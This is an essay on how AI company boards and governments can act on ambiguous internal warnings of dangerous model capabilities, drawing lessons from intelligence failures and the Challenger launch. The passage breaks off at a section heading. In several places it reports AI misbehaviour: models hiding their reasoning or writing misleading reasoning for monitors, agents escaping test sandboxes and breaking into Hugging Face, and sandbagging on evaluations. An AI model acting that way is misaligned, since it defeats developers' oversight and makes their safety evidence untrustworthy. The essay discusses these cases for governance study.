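# How boards and governments should act on ambiguous internal warnings of dangerous AI capabilities

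## What an ambiguous warning is and who has to act on it

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build AI models and use them internally before the public gets access. During that period, the company's own staff are often the only people who can notice that a model has gained a dangerous capability, meaning one that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems unaided. An internal warning is a person's report, a test result or a monitoring alert from inside the company indicating that a model may be dangerous. The warning is ambiguous when the evidence is incomplete and competent people can interpret it differently. Someone still has to decide whether to stop work on the model, restrict it, tell the government or carry on.

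On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios published warnings of this sort. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their strongest models. Internal tests had shown that the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees with direct knowledge of the models said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

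A spokesperson for OpenAI replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Six days earlier, OpenAI had described its safeguards, including sealed-off test environments and monitoring, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that “keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe”, that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

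From the article, a board member or an official can learn that the worry exists at two rival companies and concerns control of the models more than any single weapon. Neither quoted reply disputes it. But the article doesn't link the fears to a named model or a test score. Some of the sources work outside the two companies, and a reader cannot tell how many of the rest ran the tests themselves. Two dozen people who each saw something alarming would be much stronger evidence than two dozen who heard about the same alarming result, and the article is consistent with either. It gives enough reason to ask both companies for the results behind the fears, but not to choose a particular measure.

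The account also changed as it was retold. Mills had written of a debate, and of models that employees thought unsafe to release. Within a day, *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026) described a “standoff” over models that pose a danger to humanity. An official who heard the story second-hand would therefore have received a different warning.

### Three kinds of warning

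The Axios sources offered personal judgement, which can pick up things that no test was built to measure but is hard for others to check. A test result is narrower. It is a score on a set task, which a second team can try to reproduce. An incident is something a model has done. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that, in the weeks before 7 August 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environments at least three times and once broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After an incident like that, few people doubt that the model has the ability, but they argue about the cause and about whether it would happen again under normal conditions, since by Constantin's account the escapes took place with safeguards deliberately lowered.

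These kinds of warning are easy to confuse. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for tightening safeguards: the Hugging Face break-in and worrying test results for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) makes explicit that Astra did not attack Hugging Face, but a hurried reader of the August paper could conclude that it did.

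### Why the evidence is ambiguous

A test can understate what a model can do, because results depend heavily on how testers prompt the model and on its scaffolding, the surrounding software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe an old but clear example. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. A board that had seen only this result would have had no reason to worry. With new scaffolding from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of the overflows on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

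Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. They add that a model might recognise a test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI accepts at least the main point in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties and commits it to treating any one round of testing as a lower bound.

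Tests can also overstate what a model can do. If a test's questions and answers have leaked onto the public web, the model may have seen them in training and may be reciting the answers. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls this brittle memorisation and notes that test designers go to some trouble to keep their material offline. A high score can also mislead because the test is easier than the task it stands in for. For biological weapons, the experiment that would settle the question is to give amateurs a model and tell them to build and release one. Nobody can run that, so testers use easier substitutes, often questions about biology or chemistry. If a model does poorly on these after a serious effort to get the best out of it, it is unlikely to manage the harder task. A high score removes that reason for ruling out the danger, but doesn't establish that the danger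 is real.

A model's test performance may also differ from what it can do in the real world. Barnett and Thiergart point out that if a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions, one can predict its score on more questions from the same set, but real attackers do not draw their problems from a set. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the same difficulty about biology. Benchmarks are cheap to run and measure theoretical ability, but they don't show whether a motivated person could put that ability to practical use. A real setting may also allow approaches that the testers never tried, so this gap can equally be a reason for alarm, though people usually cite it as a reason for calm.

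The person giving the warning is another source of doubt. A researcher who already thinks that training should stop has some motive to see a result as alarming, but an executive with a release date has a motive to play it down, so any discount for motive has to apply to both. Incomplete knowledge is probably a more common problem than motive. Someone who tests a model's hacking ability may not know about the safeguards another team is building, and someone on the safeguards team may never have seen the raw transcripts.

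Finally, the model may distort the evidence. If the Axios sources are right about misleading displays of reasoning, a transcript that shows nothing wrong is weaker evidence than it used to be. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that once AI can automate AI research, any analysis of threats from AI should consider whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence.

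### Thresholds, and why companies say “we cannot rule it out”

That policy is a safety framework, a company's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. In the general form given by the Carnegie primer, if a model has capability X (the capability threshold), protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by an independent evaluator of AI models, counted twelve by 2025. Although the underlying concern is risk, developers settled on capability because it is easier to measure, according to an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

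OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. The company promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development. In cybersecurity, Critical means that a model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Words like "many" and "hardened" leave room for argument. The policies also change. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

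Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Under one of its thresholds, the company counts AI research as dramatically accelerated if it observes *or expects* a doubling in the rate of progress and automation is a plausible cause of much of that doubling. A model can therefore pass this threshold before any doubling has happened, and honest people looking at the same trend line can disagree about whether to expect one.

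When developers assess thresholds of this sort with tests that show only the minimum a model can do, they almost inevitably reach a point where all they can truthfully say is that they cannot rule the capability out. While a model fails the easy tests, its developer can argue that it is far from the threshold. Once the model passes them, the developer loses that argument, but, as OpenAI acknowledges, passing does not prove that the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic said it could not rule the capability out when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for people with basic technical training. The company wrote that “clearly ruling out” such risks was “not possible”, and it applied the stronger protections as a precaution. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk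 of developing bioweapons?* examines whether the tests supported that decision. OpenAI used nearly the same words as Anthropic about Astra in August 2026, and on 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

It is sensible to trigger safeguards when developers cannot rule out a dangerous capability, because this places the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. OpenAI has since gone further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial, error and reward. But “we cannot rule it out” is a poor message to a decision-maker, because it fits both a 3% and a 90% chance of danger, and a board might reasonably act quite differently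 in those two cases.

### Who sees what, and who can order what

A warning may pass through six sets of hands.

| Who | What they can see | What they can order |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Scores and transcripts from their own tests, seldom those of other teams | Almost nothing; they can report |
| Internal safety group | Results from several teams, with expert opinion | Usually nothing directly; it recommends safeguards |
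| Chief executive | Anything they ask for, mostly in summary | A pause, tighter access, a release |
| Board or trust | What management sends up, and what it thinks to ask for | Varies by company; formal approval may be limited to special cases |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the company opens to them | Nothing; they can advise and sometimes publish |
| Government office | What the law requires companies to report, and what they volunteer | Whatever its legal powers allow |

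Important details differ between companies. At OpenAI the internal group is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. It recommends safeguards, the leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. Outsiders may find it hard to tell who does the underlying work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, says that the Financial Times reported the disbanding of the company's preparedness team in July, and that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

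Anthropic gives more power to one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves development and deployment decisions and, with the chief executive, makes the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. After those two approve the assessment, it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The trust can also request an outside review. Reviewers then receive the assessment within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them for public comments within 30 days.

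These procedures are for a report that appears every three to six months, but a warning can arise much faster. OpenAI reached its view of Astra after a few days of testing. A board that waits for the regular report may therefore learn of a warning only after management has responded to it.

Government offices have the least direct access to the evidence. OpenAI has committed to reporting incidents to the authorities where the law requires it, and its framework lists employees, automated monitoring and the press among the ways it may first learn of one. But the framework's risk assessments apply to externally deployed models, and to internal models only in some cases, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. The employees who spoke to Axios were worried about models that no outsiders had used.

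### Signal, noise and the base rate

All these people need a few terms from research on warnings, which a smoke alarm in a block of flats can illustrate. The signal is the evidence that bears on the danger, such as smoke from a real fire. Noise is everything else that can hide the signal, such as steam, dust and burnt toast. If the alarm rings for toast, that is a false alarm. A miss is when a fire starts and the alarm stays silent, or when it rings and everyone stays in bed.

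The base rate is how often fires happen, whether or not an alarm rings. Suppose the block has one fire a year, which the alarm catches, and the alarm also rings 49 times for toast. Any given ring then has a one in 50 chance of meaning fire. In a block with ten fires a year and just as much toast, the chance rises to ten in 59, or about one in six, even though the alarm is no better. Residents of the first block should still walk downstairs when it rings, because that is easy to do, but it would be unwise to flood the block each time.

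Nobody knows the base rate of dangerous AI capabilities with any confidence. Companies have issued few public warnings of the "cannot rule it out" kind, and they rarely settle the question afterwards, though OpenAI did with Astra. A decision-maker therefore has to guess how common the danger is. It helps to state that guess, because two people who agree on every test result can still disagree about the warning simply because their guesses differ.

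Handling a warning involves six tasks, roughly in this order. The researcher has to report it to someone with the authority to act. Someone has to word it so that the reader can tell how likely and how serious the danger is. The recipients weigh the evidence against the drawbacks of each possible measure. They have others verify the warning by repeating the tests or looking for an innocent explanation. They often act before the checking is complete, so they mostly use interim measures, which are reversible steps such as a pause or tighter access. Eventually they either make the measures permanent or stand down, which means lifting the measures and closing the warning.

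## What research on past warning failures found

Most research on mishandled warnings comes from the study of intelligence, meaning governments' efforts to learn what rival states and armed groups intend. Since the 1960s, scholars in this field have tried to explain why attacks surprised leaders whose own staff had evidence that one was coming. They disagree about the cause, which matters for choosing a remedy. A board that blames scattered evidence will build a better reporting system, but that system will change little if the board itself is the problem.

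### Pearl Harbor and the buried signals

The founding case is Japan's attack on the US fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) concluded that the Americans had many relevant pieces of information, but these were spread across agencies and no one at the centre had put them together. Other evidence pointed to a Japanese advance to the south or into Siberia, and security rules kept some material from people who could have used it. The book introduced the idea of a signal lost in noise to the study of warnings.

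*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes how the US military handled warnings before the attack on Pearl Harbor. On 27 November the Navy warned that Japan's fleet seemed ready for a sudden move, though naval analysts in Hawaii expected an attack on British Malaya. The Army's commander in Hawaii knew of this warning but had orders to tell as few people as possible, and his own intelligence staff never received it. The Navy also withheld the news that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes. At 7:02 on the morning of the attack, about an hour before it began, Army radar detected a group of aircraft. The lieutenant on duty took them for American bombers due from the mainland, told the two privates at the radar to disregard them, and did not radio the aircraft to check.

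People had imagined the attack on Pearl Harbor before it happened, but they lacked evidence specific enough to make them expect it that week. In December 1940 the admiral commanding naval forces in Hawaii wrote that Japan's first blow would probably be an air strike on Pearl Harbor, and in naval war games the team playing Japan opened with such a strike. This record is hard to reconcile with the finding of an official inquiry, quoted in the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, that put much of the blame on a lack of imagination.

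### Betts on the people who receive warnings

Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, doubted that collecting scattered evidence in one place, or any other reorganisation, could prevent major failures. He mostly blamed the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. In a later book, which the CIA reviewed in *Enemies of Intelligence*, he wrote that failures happen “more often at the consuming than the producing end of intelligence”.

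Betts argues against the usual reforms because each creates a new problem. For example, a rule against relying too much on raw reports would encourage leaders to rely too much on their analysts' finished assessments, and vice versa. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision-makers focused on the latest raw data and neglected the analysis. A year earlier, before the war between Egypt and Israel, officials had disregarded warning signs that contradicted finished assessments.

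Another popular reform is to have advisers argue opposing cases in front of the leader. Betts objects that this strengthens wrong arguments as well as right ones, and that leaders who are not experts struggle to judge between experts who disagree. Most board members would be in that position if two research teams interpreted the same test result differently. They couldn't solve the problem by reading everything themselves, either. Betts recalls that even as a junior member of the US National Security Council staff, he never had time to read all the analyses relevant to his own work.

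He concluded that some failures are inevitable. The CIA's reviewer takes him to mean that better procedures still help, but only marginally. A company that has adopted a good escalation policy should therefore not assume that it has solved the problem.

### Israel in October 1973

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israel's defence depended on reservists, and it expected to have 48 hours' clear warning to call them up. According to Copple, Israeli intelligence had plenty of evidence about Egypt's preparations but misread it.

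The misreading began with a reasonable belief that Egypt would open any war by bombing its enemy's air force, as its Soviet-style military doctrine required. Israeli analysts therefore assumed, in an informal checklist they called "the Concept", that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter an Israeli counterattack deep into its territory. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had his staff watch the Egyptian airfields and judged that Egypt's air force could not be ready before the winter. But the Egyptians had also concluded that their air force would take unacceptable losses, so they dropped the opening bombing campaign that Zeira was watching for and planned to send ground troops across the Suez Canal first.

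Egypt also gave the Israelis a harmless explanation for its troop build-up. It had held exercises near the canal every year since the late 1960s, so Israeli analysts expected a surge of troops. About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was mobilising four divisions of reservists for the latest exercise, which at any other time of year would have been a serious warning. On 4 October it said it had released 20,000 of them, which looked like the end of an exercise. Israel's senior commanders realised only on 5 October that this was more than an exercise, when more infantry and munitions were already moving towards the canal. They ordered a partial call-up the next morning, two days later than their own plans required.

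An earlier alert had made things worse. Betts reports that the Israeli command had thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did in October, but none came in May. David Elazar, the chief of staff, had wrongly expected one, and he complained afterwards that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. In October he was right but could not persuade his colleagues. Betts heard this detail privately from another scholar, Michael Handel, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the rest of the story, but it is an early example of what researchers now call the cry-wolf effect.

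Israel's leaders also had sensible reasons to hesitate. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, notes that mobilising would have hurt the economy and might have pushed Egypt and Syria towards war. An executive who fears that a pause will cost money and hand the lead to a rival has similar reasons to hesitate.

After the war, an official commission recommended making more room for dissent in intelligence analysis. Fifty years later, according to Copple, Israeli intelligence officers dismissed a report of Hamas's plan for a mass attack as “aspirational” 14 months before Hamas carried it out. Betts had given the decay of reforms as one reason for his pessimism.

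### How precise a warning has to be

Neither Wohlstetter nor Betts explains very well why warnings sometimes work. Dahl (2013), in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, compared failures with successes and found that success needed both precise information about a particular attack and leaders willing to act on it. His best pair of cases is Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later. Before Pearl Harbor, the naval intelligence officer Edward Layton noticed that Japan's carriers had gone quiet on the radio and assumed that they were still in home waters. By the time of Midway, American codebreakers could read part of the Japanese navy's traffic, and Layton told his admiral, Chester Nimitz, the day, hour and bearing on which the carriers would appear. As War on the Rocks recounts in *The Battle of Midway*, Nimitz told him afterwards that he had been out by five minutes, five degrees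 and five miles. The second time, the same officer had much better information and a commander who had just learned how much harm ignoring a warning could do.

Dahl (2011) made a similar argument about terrorism in *The Plots that Failed*, which collected 176 failed plots against American targets between 1987 and 2010. Most plots that the authorities stopped failed because police or intelligence services learned exactly what a specific group was planning, usually through ordinary means such as informants and tips from the public. Brilliant analysts linking scattered clues foiled few of the 176.

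Later work gives Dahl some support. Proctor (2025), reviewing *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, a collection of 16 short studies, found none that contradicted him. One study did show the value of a vaguer warning. Officials had warned in general terms that hostile states might buy their way into sensitive technology. Their warning led to a law that the government later used to stop a sale to a Russia-connected firm. Dahl's own book, *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, is weaker on some cases than on others. The reviewer for Strategic Studies Quarterly thought its nine shorter studies cursory and complained that its treatment of the 1973 attack on Israel looked only at what the Americans had missed, although the Israelis were the ones who needed to act.

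Copple argues that waiting for precise evidence before acting is itself a dangerous error, though a leader could read Dahl as a reason to wait. American military planners distinguish ambiguous warning, such as troop movements that might be an exercise, from the unambiguous warning that is supposed to arrive in the last days before a war. She describes a planning meeting at which officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to define "unambiguous warning" and disagreed more at the end than at the start. She advises writing plans that start from ambiguous warning and do not depend on anything clearer. The economist Thomas Schelling made the same point in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, which SKMurphy quotes in *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). He wrote that people hold back until they are certain the crisis has come, and by then they have usually missed their chance to act.

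Dahl describes what has persuaded leaders in the past, while Copple describes what they should be ready to act on. If both are right, a company needs a way to get specific evidence quickly and some measures it is willing to take before that evidence arrives. If Israel had mobilised for every Egyptian exercise, it would have done so needlessly several times before 1973, and Copple's article does not weigh the burden of those false alarms against the harm of the surprise attack.

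### Iraq and the weapons that were not there

The 2002–03 assessments of Iraq's weapons overstated the threat. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The search teams that followed found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

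Here too the analysts began with a reasonable belief. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that its nuclear work was further along than the agencies had thought, and the agencies did not want to underestimate Iraq again. Iraq had in fact destroyed most of its stocks in 1991, but it kept poor records of the destruction and obstructed the inspectors for years. Analysts who were sure that the weapons existed took the lack of evidence as a sign of skilful hiding, so they no longer counted an empty warehouse as evidence against their theory.

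Each piece of evidence was weak on its own. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes, and the CIA believed they were parts for uranium enrichment centrifuges. Specialists at the US Department of Energy, who knew centrifuges best, thought the tubes were more likely for ordinary rockets. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. American analysts received his reports only second-hand. Each claim made the others seem more credible, and the summaries that leaders read overstated how certain the evidence was.

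By the standards of the surprise-attack literature, much went well before the Iraq war. The agencies issued a warning, it reached the top, and the leaders were more than willing to listen. But receptive leaders are an advantage only when they also ask how good the evidence is. These leaders also had a way to check the warning. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and in early March 2003 the head of the nuclear inspectorate told the Security Council that his teams had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Less than two weeks later, while the checking was still under way, leaders launched an invasion that they could not reverse.

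The case also suggests that the error officials fear more depends a good deal on which one they made last. A former US intelligence officer makes a common argument in The Cipher Brief that officials prefer to wait because a decision-maker who acts on a false warning faces visible personal consequences, while the blame for ignoring a true one spreads across the institution. That fits Elazar's experience after May 1973. But after the shock of 1991 and the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials had more to fear from missing a threat than from exaggerating one.

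When the United States warned in the winter of 2021–22 that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, the French and German governments did not believe it. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to get home overland. Ikani names the memory of the mistake over Iraq as a significant reason for their disbelief, along with the fall of Kabul a few months before, which had surprised the United States.

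### What a collection of disasters cannot show

Most of this research is flawed because scholars start with a disaster and then search the files for signs that it was coming. They nearly always find some, partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. Wohlstetter admitted that relevant signals are much easier to sort from the rest after the event. Even without that bias, studying disasters would show only how often signals preceded them. To estimate how likely a signal is to be followed by disaster, a decision-maker also needs a count of the occasions when similar signals meant nothing.

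Betts repeats a story about an official who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues came to him with predictions of war, and every year he told them they were mistaken. "I was only wrong twice," he said. He was right in most years, but his two errors were about world wars that killed millions of people. A historian who studied only 1914 and 1939 would find that the colleagues had been right and would miss all the years when they were wrong.

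Studying successful warnings does not remove the problem. Dahl acknowledges that his 176 cases are all failed plots, so he cannot say whether informants and tips were just as common in plots that succeeded. Successful warnings are also hard to recognise. If an attacker calls off the attack because the defender has mobilised, the warning looks like a false alarm.

Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, tested what some scholars call the First Law of Intelligence Failure, the claim that sufficient signals are always available beforehand. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, finds a paradox in Betts's work, that accurate signals are always in the intelligence system but failures happen anyway. Kern and colleagues analysed declassified US State Department cables from 1973 to 1979, about 14,000 on Afghanistan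 and 31,000 on Iran after cleaning. Each country had a famous surprise in 1979, the Soviet invasion in Afghanistan and the fall of the Shah in Iran. They used the calm years up to the mid-1970s for comparison.

A language model converted each cable into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, so that cables on similar subjects have similar numbers. The researchers looked for single signals by searching each 90-day period for cables unlike the others. They ran this search with nine settings and kept only the cables that turned up under at least three. They looked for what intelligence officers call "connected dots" by averaging the cables' numbers over each 30-day period and checking for abrupt shifts in the average or the spread.

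Unusual cables were slightly more frequent in the first half of the period, rather than increasing before the crises. Some look prophetic now, such as a 1978 report that the exiled cleric Ayatollah Khomeini was getting arms from Libya. But cables from 1973 and 1976 about student protests and labour unrest in Iran also stood out, and those troubles did not spread. Several of the unusual cables from Afghanistan in 1979 were reassuring, expressing doubt that Moscow meant to intervene. Abrupt shifts did become more common as the crises approached, though they were no larger than earlier fluctuations. An analyst reading the cables at the time would have seen a steady flow of ambiguous reports.

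The result weakens the First Law but does not refute it. An unusual cable is not necessarily important, and one of the strongest outliers concerned the trade in dried apricots. The method may also miss a growing crisis, because cables about the same unrest stop being unusual once there are many of them. The researchers had only diplomatic traffic, while analysts at the time also had secret sources, and they had to guess where the "successful" years ended. Still, they examined the same kind of evidence from periods when nothing followed, which the case studies mostly do not.

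### Degrees of failure

Kern and colleagues came to doubt that "success" and "failure" are useful labels. Ikani proposes instead to grade three parts of a warning separately: whether analysts understood the threat in time, whether the warning reached the right people, and whether those people took it seriously. The five possible grades are full success, near success, a moderate mixture, significant failure and complete failure. She tried the scheme on three cases.

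| Case | Analysis | Communication | Reception by leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate |
| The EU before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate | Near success | Significant failure |

In the American case, better analysis would not have helped, a fact that a single verdict would hide. US agencies knew in 2015 that Russian hackers were inside the network of the Democratic National Committee, the party's governing body. An FBI agent called the committee's switchboard, which put him through to the general help desk. A staff member who later spoke to him wrote only a mild memo, partly because he doubted that the caller was from the FBI. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, nine months after the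 first call, and the following month WikiLeaks published about 20,000 emails.

Before Russia annexed Crimea, the most explicit warnings came from the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers. Other European officials saw both men as hawks on Russia and discounted their warnings. A safety researcher with a reputation for worrying may get the same response.

Ikani's grades are one scholar's judgement, and in all three of her cases the danger was real. Her scheme can also handle a false alarm such as Iraq, which would score well on communication and badly on analysis. On reception, she asks leaders to take a warning seriously and then accept or dismiss it on its substance, so eagerness to accept it would not be enough for a good grade.

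### What carries over to an AI company

Much of the difficulty in these cases came from deliberate deception by an enemy. Egypt staged exercises, and Japan sent false radio traffic to disguise the position of its fleet. An AI company testing its own model usually faces nothing like this, unless the model hides its reasoning or underperforms on purpose. The literature on deception would then be relevant.

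Tests can also be repeated. A company can keep a copy of the model, run the test again with different prompts and give it to a second team, whereas Israel could not rerun the Egyptian army's movements in October 1973. This makes it easier to choose between acting on an ambiguous warning and waiting for a precise one. A few days of work may produce the specific evidence that Dahl found persuasive, provided that the model is restrained in the meantime. In this respect, engineering disputes over test data, such as the one before the Challenger launch, are a closer match than wars.

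Intelligence services had decades of exercises, crises and wars to learn from, yet scholars who study them cannot say how often a given signal comes to nothing. AI companies have less experience to draw on, since they have had safety frameworks only since 2023. Kern and colleagues suggest that researchers should classify signals before anyone knows the outcome. A company could do this with fairly little effort by recording every internal warning when it arises, estimating how likely the danger is, and adding the outcome later. The record would have to include the warnings that came to nothing, because historians of disasters never see those.

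An AI company's commercial stake has no close parallel in the older cases. Israeli leaders worried about the cost of mobilising, but their country would also suffer if they were wrong. A company collects the revenue from a release, while much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on other people. Betts's suspicion of the people who receive warnings should therefore apply more strongly to executives, and an official who hears about a model from its developer is hearing from a company that a delay would hurt. An article in The Cipher Brief, written by someone who now runs intelligence for a large company, adds that corporate boards often hear about threats they could not turn into a single concrete task.

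The Concept may be the closest parallel. A safety framework also tells people in advance what a dangerous development will look like, and a company needs one because staff would otherwise argue about every result from scratch. But the Israelis were watching airfields when the attack came over the canal. If a framework defines the danger as a model breaking into hardened systems unaided, a team testing for that may likewise pay too little attention to a model that gets in by persuading an employee to hand over a password.

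## Getting a warning from the researcher to the board

A warning has to pass through several people before it reaches a company's board, and any of them can stop it. The researcher may say nothing. If she speaks up, her manager may tone the warning down, a committee may ask for more data while the work continues, and an executive may settle the matter without telling the directors.

### Researchers who stay silent

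Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees, and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise a concern they thought important with a boss. Their most common fear was being seen as troublemakers, and some thought speaking up would change nothing. The sample is small, and the 85% includes anyone who had kept quiet even once, so it doesn't show how often people hold back. Still, a researcher with ambiguous evidence has all these reasons to keep quiet, as well as the chance that she is wrong.

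Staff at AI companies have also had money at stake. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, put nearly $2 million at risk, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI. OpenAI dropped the practice after the press reported it. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to provide an anonymous route to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that about half the signatories withheld their names.

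### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, 34 engineers and managers at three sites discussed by telephone whether NASA should launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. Engineers in Utah at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets, objected to the launch. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments against burning gas. Rubber stiffens in the cold and closes a gap more slowly, and forecasters expected the temperature at the Florida launch site to fall well below freezing overnight.

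The main call began at about 8:45 p.m. Florida time. Thiokol had faxed 13 charts to the other sites. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that soot had blown past the first of the two O-rings in a joint on the coldest launch so far, when the joints were at 53°F (12°C). He said this was the worst case anyone had seen. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F.

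NASA's managers attacked the argument. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. He asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice-president for the boosters, then asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their evidence again with a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot, and gave up when they saw they were persuading nobody. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to “take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat”. Four managers, including Lund, then decided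 in favour of launching without asking the engineers for a vote.

When the call resumed, Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. A NASA manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, would not sign the recommendation, so Kilminster signed it in Utah. Reinartz and Mulloy considered the matter closed at their level and did not report it to the two higher officials responsible for the launch. Challenger took off at 11:38 the next morning, at 36°F, and broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

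Lund later told the presidential commission on the accident that in earlier reviews Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that night it seemed to have to prove that it was not. When the evidence is incomplete, whoever has to prove their case will almost always fail. The engineers had better evidence than they used. They had compared only the flights with damaged seals, and among those, temperature seemed to make little difference. The commission counted every flight and found damage on three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above and on all four launches below 66°F.

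Senior officials had been missing information for months. After serious seal damage in 1985, Mulloy's project placed a formal launch constraint on the joint, which he waived for six flights in a row. The officials above him didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, asked people at NASA how likely they were to lose a shuttle. Working engineers estimated roughly one flight in 100, and managers one in 100,000.

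### Why the launch decision seemed normal

The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself “to accommodate a major customer”. The sociologist Vaughan (1996) gives a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision*. After years of studying the records, she concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find that they knowingly broke them to stay on schedule.

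Engineers first found O-ring damage after a shuttle flight in 1981. They studied it, decided the safety margin was large enough, and accepted it. Each safe return made the next, slightly worse, case easier to accept. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Thiokol's engineers had taken part in those decisions, so their recommendation in January 1986 contradicted a position their company had helped to form.

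NASA's managers also routinely challenged engineers hard and expected numbers in reply. Boisjoly could say that the cold was a move "away from goodness", but he could not calculate how far. Some NASA engineers who shared his worry said nothing. The managers in Florida and Alabama did not know that the engineers in Utah still objected after the break.

Boisjoly and McDonald, who were both there, continued to blame pressure from managers. Vaughan's account does not rule that out, since pressure works best on people who have no accepted way to resist it. But if she is right, more honest managers following the same habits might well have launched too. A company would then do more by settling beforehand who has to prove what, and by asking each specialist by name whether their objection still stands, than by finding more honest managers.

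### Two e-mails to OpenAI's executives

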